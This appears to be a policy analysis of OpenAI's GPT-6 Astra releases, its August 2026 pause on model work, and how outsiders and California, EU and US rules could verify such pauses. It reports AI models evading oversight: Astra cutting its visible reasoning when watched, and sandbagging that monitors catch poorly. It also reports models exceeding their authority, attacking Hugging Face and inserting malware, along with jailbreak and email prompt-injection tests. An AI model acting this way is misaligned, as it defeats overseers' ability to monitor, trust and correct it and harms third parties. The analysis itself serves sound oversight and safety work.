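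Most of the evidence that Astra can hide its actions comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. But in one test, Astra wrote less reasoning simply because it knew a monitor was reading it. Monitors that could also see its actions still caught every attack in that test, so they should be good at catching an obvious break-in, though they are much weaker against sandbagging.

### Which defenders get help

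Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cyber defence. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get access within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a tier in which vetted users get fewer refusals.

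These restrictions greatly affect defenders. A security team that suspects a flaw often wants a proof of concept, a small working exploit that confirms the flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing.

| Share of defensive tasks completed | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

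At these rates, a team with 50 suspected flaws could confirm about one with standard access and about 46 with Daybreak Blue. Sol completed 5% of the proof-of-concept tasks with standard access, so the more capable model gives ordinary defenders slightly less help with this job. OpenAI also ran these tests, which do not measure how often real customers are refused.

The restriction is still reasonable at launch. A defender who cannot confirm a flaw can often fix it anyway and loses mainly time, while an attacker with a working exploit can immediately use it against everyone who has not installed a fix. OpenAI's filters cannot reliably distinguish defenders from attackers, because both may send the same request.

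But delay does more harm as other capable models spread, since attackers may use them to find the same flaws. It also hurts some defenders more than others. A large company can apply for its whole team, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program has to verify their identity and wait for access to expand. OpenAI is also restricting access in what it considers high-risk jurisdictions, where hospitals and power companies need protection as much as they do anywhere else. A fair scheme would prioritize the people who maintain the most exposed software, and OpenAI could publish how many applicants it refuses and how long the others wait.

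According to Axios, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop work unrelated to security, especially work by agents that run for a long time.

A criminal can get around vetting by taking over an approved account. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on stronger account security, and it continues to monitor them. This monitoring is especially important because these users give Astra hard hacking tasks and it refuses fewer of their requests, conditions similar to those in AISI's simulation.

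### Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview

OpenAI released Astra with limits but withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal alignment tests. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a limited release.

| Model | Decision | Protects best against | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General release with restricted cyber functions | Casual misuse | New jailbreaks, and unauthorised actions by customers' agents |
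| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld | Any harm through customers' use | Theft, and escape during internal work |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited release | Misuse by strangers | Misuse of approved accounts, and unauthorised actions by approved users' agents |

A limited release suits a model whose main danger is misuse by malicious users, but it does much less about a model that oversteps on its own. Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, tried to get malware into a real project during tests by AISI, which is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find. If the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its own conduct, giving the model only to vetted customers would not have solved that problem, and withholding the model was the better choice.

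OpenAI's decision also shows that its release gate can stop a product even when the company has strong commercial reasons to launch one. Whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both versions of Astra is less clear, because its framework gives no figure for how often a releasable model may exceed its authority. Astra went on sale despite AISI's 12% result, so outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to see where OpenAI set the limit.

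The benefit of a limited release also depends on what other companies sell. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. By that measure, Anthropic was restricting an ability that a competitor's model already matched. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview was far ahead of the models then sold to the public. The restriction probably kept a dangerous skill from the public for a while and gave defenders some time to prepare.

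A developer can also widen a release without a new model. On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computers and browsers. The agents read a constant stream of messages, so OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could take control of them. None of the 16,600 attack emails sent across 100 simulated runs succeeded. The extra test was sensible because an agent that works for days has more chances to go wrong than one that answers a single request.

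The launch came two days before OpenAI ended its September pause on internal work with its most capable models. The paused work may have involved newer models than Astra, and customers' agents ran with production safeguards that research models often lack. Even so, OpenAI was expanding what customers could do with Astra while it was still fixing its own research environments.

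## Checking from outside that the rule was followed

Almost everything the public knows about the August pause comes from OpenAI. The company wrote the rule and can rewrite it. It also judged the evidence on Astra, decided which work could continue and announced when the rest restarted. OpenAI may still behave well, but outsiders have to rely on its own account to judge whether it does.

The same difficulty came up in July, before OpenAI had announced anything about Astra. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) quoted several experts who thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached the Critical threshold, at which the framework required a halt. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical label. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this, but promised a technical report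 after its review.

Even the critics could not be sure whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, though OpenAI had test results that could have settled the matter. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put the models at Critical. But he pointed out that the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws used in July would qualify.

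### What an outsider would need to see

To confirm that a pause happened and covered the required work, an outsider would need records that companies do not normally publish.

| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which rule applied that day? | Dated copies of the framework and of the detailed security requirements |
| Which jobs did the rule cover? | A full list of jobs using the model, taken from the system that assigns GPUs |
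| Did those jobs stop? | Computing logs for each job, and records of who used the weights |
| Who allowed exceptions? | Signed decisions with times and reasons |
| Did restarted jobs meet the standard? | Test results from someone outside the team that owned the job |
| Did the work move elsewhere? | Computing use for other models, including on rented machines |

OpenAI's GPU figures for August partly answer two of these questions, because they show less computing for Astra-class models and more for others. But they cover only the RL workloads that OpenAI chose to analyse, and no outsider has confirmed them.

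An auditor could check a random sample of jobs instead of every one. Suppose a company says it paused 400 jobs, but 20 of them kept running. If the auditor picks 60 jobs at random and checks their logs, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 96%. A company that expected such a check would be very likely to get caught if it let 20 jobs continue.

Sampling only works if the list of jobs is complete, because the auditor cannot sample a job that the company left off. The auditor therefore needs the total computing use as well. If a cluster used 1 million GPU-hours in a week and the listed jobs account for 970,000, the company has to explain the other 30,000. This check would make a large training run hard to hide, but it would miss a very small job or one on a cluster the auditor does not know about.

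Since these records contain trade secrets and security details, the company could show them only to an auditor, who would publish just the conclusions.

### When the developer explains what its rule meant

A log can show whether a job stopped, but somebody still has to decide whether the rule required it to stop. OpenAI had to make a similar decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and its framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of such a model.

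OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had recently realised the wording was "ambiguous". It had intended to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

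OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for about five months. The monitors checked activity only after it had happened, so they could not prevent harm. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document where it must show that its protections are sufficient. If the framework did require the safeguards, the monitoring alone did not satisfy it.

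Nolan reports that safety experts objected at the time, saying the framework required the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply without long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's version is reasonable as a policy, because a model that can't work unsupervised for long has less opportunity to sabotage research or copy itself. It is less convincing as a reading of the text. OpenAI conceded that the wording could give the impression that any internal deployment at High needed the safeguards. It also published its explanation with the model, when the narrower reading was already in its interest. A company that finds its rule is broader than it intended should follow the rule as written until it has published a correction.

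By July the narrower reading no longer helped OpenAI much. The models that attacked Hugging Face had worked on their own for days, so they seem to have had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said was missing in February. Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could still have argued that a hacking test was not "large-scale internal deployment".

An outside reviewer could help without taking over the company's decisions. OpenAI could ask the reviewer for a written opinion whenever it wants to rely on a narrower reading of its framework, and publish the opinion before acting. In February, the reviewer might well have agreed that long-range autonomy should matter, but asked for a proper test of it first.

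### The preparedness team and the unfinished rewrite

In August, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI still had the team that used to assess these risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, relayed the report and added that the company called the change streamlining before going public. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk.

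An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Neither account disputes that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff. They disagree mainly about whether those staff still form a team. Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture. This is a real drawback, because an attack like July's involves cyber skill, misalignment and weak security at once. But specialists may judge cyber evidence better than a general team would, and a common manager can bring their findings together.

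The question is more important because, if the Financial Times is right, OpenAI reorganised the work about a week before it had to decide whether Astra might be Critical. Outsiders do not know who prepared the evidence for that decision or whether anyone involved disagreed with it.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. On 18 August it said that future models needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document. Axios reported that most of the framework dated from 2023, and that OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a general tightening, not just a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

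OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet, and the latest public text is still the one from April 2025. The company was still using that version's levels in November, when it rated its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It has introduced safety cases, wider monitoring and offline training through separate posts. These measures are mostly stricter than the old framework, but an outsider has to piece the current rule together from the 2025 text and those posts.

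Rewriting a policy doesn't necessarily weaken it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the commentary on the 2025 revision, judged that version better structured and much better on the risks of internal deployment, but found its safeguards against misalignment inadequate. Outsiders can make such a comparison only when they have both texts. Until OpenAI publishes the new text, it should treat the halt clause as binding and make any exception public.

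### What California's law covers

The most relevant law in force is California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

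This turns some of a company's promises into legal duties, but the company chooses which promises go into the document. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework as that document. When publishing it on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The Governance Framework repeats the description of Critical cyber capability almost word for word as its third tier of cyber risk, but omits the promise to halt development. It allows continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable and rules out deployment where the risk is too high. If OpenAI broke the halt clause, it would therefore probably not violate California's rule that a company follow its own framework, unless a court treated both documents as one.

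The law may still apply to what a developer says about a pause. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that announced a pause and secretly carried on could break this rule, even though the law did not require the pause. But an official would first need a reason to suspect that the work had continued.

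OpenAI also takes a narrow view of internal use. California requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to its document, OpenAI applies its risk process to released models and, "in some cases", to internal models, but only for the risk of circumventing oversight. It does not specify which cases. The document covers some other internal risks by describing protections for unreleased weights and against disloyal staff, but a reader cannot tell whether the full process applied to Astra in August.

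California's officials may know more than the public. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Officials could use them to ask about a dangerous model before its release. However, the developer writes both the assessment and the summary. A pause could also begin and end between summaries, since OpenAI stopped and restarted its largest run well within three months.

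The law's duty to report incidents did not apply to the July attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most qualifying incidents involve injury, death or a catastrophe. The kind closest to the July attack is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that agents that exploit a flaw in a package service are breaking in rather than deceiving anyone.

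In late August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the incident of 20 September, when a model reached a public chatbot without taking anyone's confidential information.

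Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit, a Business Insider journalist, suggested more cynically that OpenAI is advertising how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. Both can be right, because a rule that suits OpenAI's image would still give the state information it did not receive in July.

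California gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, with a justification, so the company could change its rule on the first day of a two-week pause and publish the new text after the pause had ended. The duty to publish may not apply to the Preparedness Framework at all, because OpenAI has designated the Governance Framework for this purpose. A requirement to publish changes before relying on them, except for emergency changes that make the rule stricter, would solve the timing problem.

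Employees are probably the best source on whether a paused job really stopped, and the law protects those who report concerns. They can report to the state, which must publish anonymised, combined figures on such reports every year from 2027. Those figures may reveal a general problem, but readers can't use them to check whether a particular company kept a particular promise.

### Europe, and the laws still to begin

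Nolan notes that the European Union has required frontier developers to adopt a safety policy since August 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts California's published reports with the EU's disclosures, which go directly to regulators. A regulator can receive details that a company would remove from a public report, so disclosure to regulators should be better suited to checking a pause.

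But OpenAI's account of its duties under the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply, again concentrates on released models. OpenAI promises to update a model's safety report if new evidence, such as a serious incident, materially undermines the case for accepting the risk, and to decide every six months whether its most capable models need an update. Under these commitments, a regulator would not necessarily learn in August that work on an unreleased model had stopped, or which parts of it had continued.

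| Source of assurance | Status | What it can reach before release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Confidential summaries of internal risk, and reports of the gravest incidents |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety policies required since August 2025 | Disclosures to regulators, mainly about released models on OpenAI's account |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Untested |
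| Illinois's audit law | Passed | Depends on what auditors may inspect |
| US government review before release | Order signed in June 2026 | Models that are about to be released |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges | Whatever access the developer agrees to |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor, with no legal force behind the promise |

The Next Web describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's, and OpenAI has backed both. The New York start date comes from an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. Neither law could have helped anyone check the August pause at the time. An audit law could add a great deal if it lets auditors examine training and internal use, but very little if they only confirm that a company has published the right documents.

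Officials can also demand answers after something goes wrong. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated. California's lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to hand over internal records. But the letter and the lawsuit both came after the attack, and a court may need years to establish facts that a monitor with the right access could have found within hours.

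### Government testers and embedded evaluators

Government testers can examine a model before its public release. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-5.3-Codex to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI spent about ten hours building a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. With up to 200 attempts at each request, the jailbreak got forbidden help on 77.8% of a test set OpenAI supplied. CAISI used the model to find new bugs in real software and found that it still produced results after working for tens of hours.

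This shows that a capable outsider can learn a lot in a short time. However, both institutes were testing a model that OpenAI had chosen to give them. They could judge what it could do and how well its safeguards worked, which would help to check a finding of Critical, but they could not tell from the model whether a training job in OpenAI's cluster had stopped on 7 August.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026, which EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises, has a similar limit. According to PPC Land, it provides for a government review of up to 30 days before release, after industry objected to a draft that proposed 90 days. The prototype behind most of the July attack would not have reached this review, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

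Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could see much more. They could look at the list of jobs, read the logs and ask an engineer why a particular run was still going. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed in September to hosting embedded evaluators and that OpenAI promised to do the same.

How much of this the public learns depends on the terms of the evaluation. The Straits Times reported that for the pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research gave the company the right to redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, could not independently disclose those redactions. AI companies also worry that an evaluator might take their secrets to a rival. To address part of that risk, the researchers in the pilot used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

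A company could protect its secrets and still let an evaluator say publicly whether they saw every record they asked for, whether the jobs on the list stopped, and how many exceptions the company granted. This information would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor. The company should not be able to edit the evaluator's answers, because the public then couldn't tell whether the evaluator had found no problems or the company had deleted them.

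The four groups that OpenAI named in November are to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These matter more over the long run than any single pause, but the groups could assess all three without checking whether a paused job stopped. OpenAI would have to add that task explicitly.

OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. The auditor could do the sampling described above, but the accord is voluntary, so a company could legally refuse to hand over its logs. To make its next pause credible to outsiders, a developer could appoint the auditor beforehand and send over the job list on the day the pause begins, before anyone has had time to alter it.
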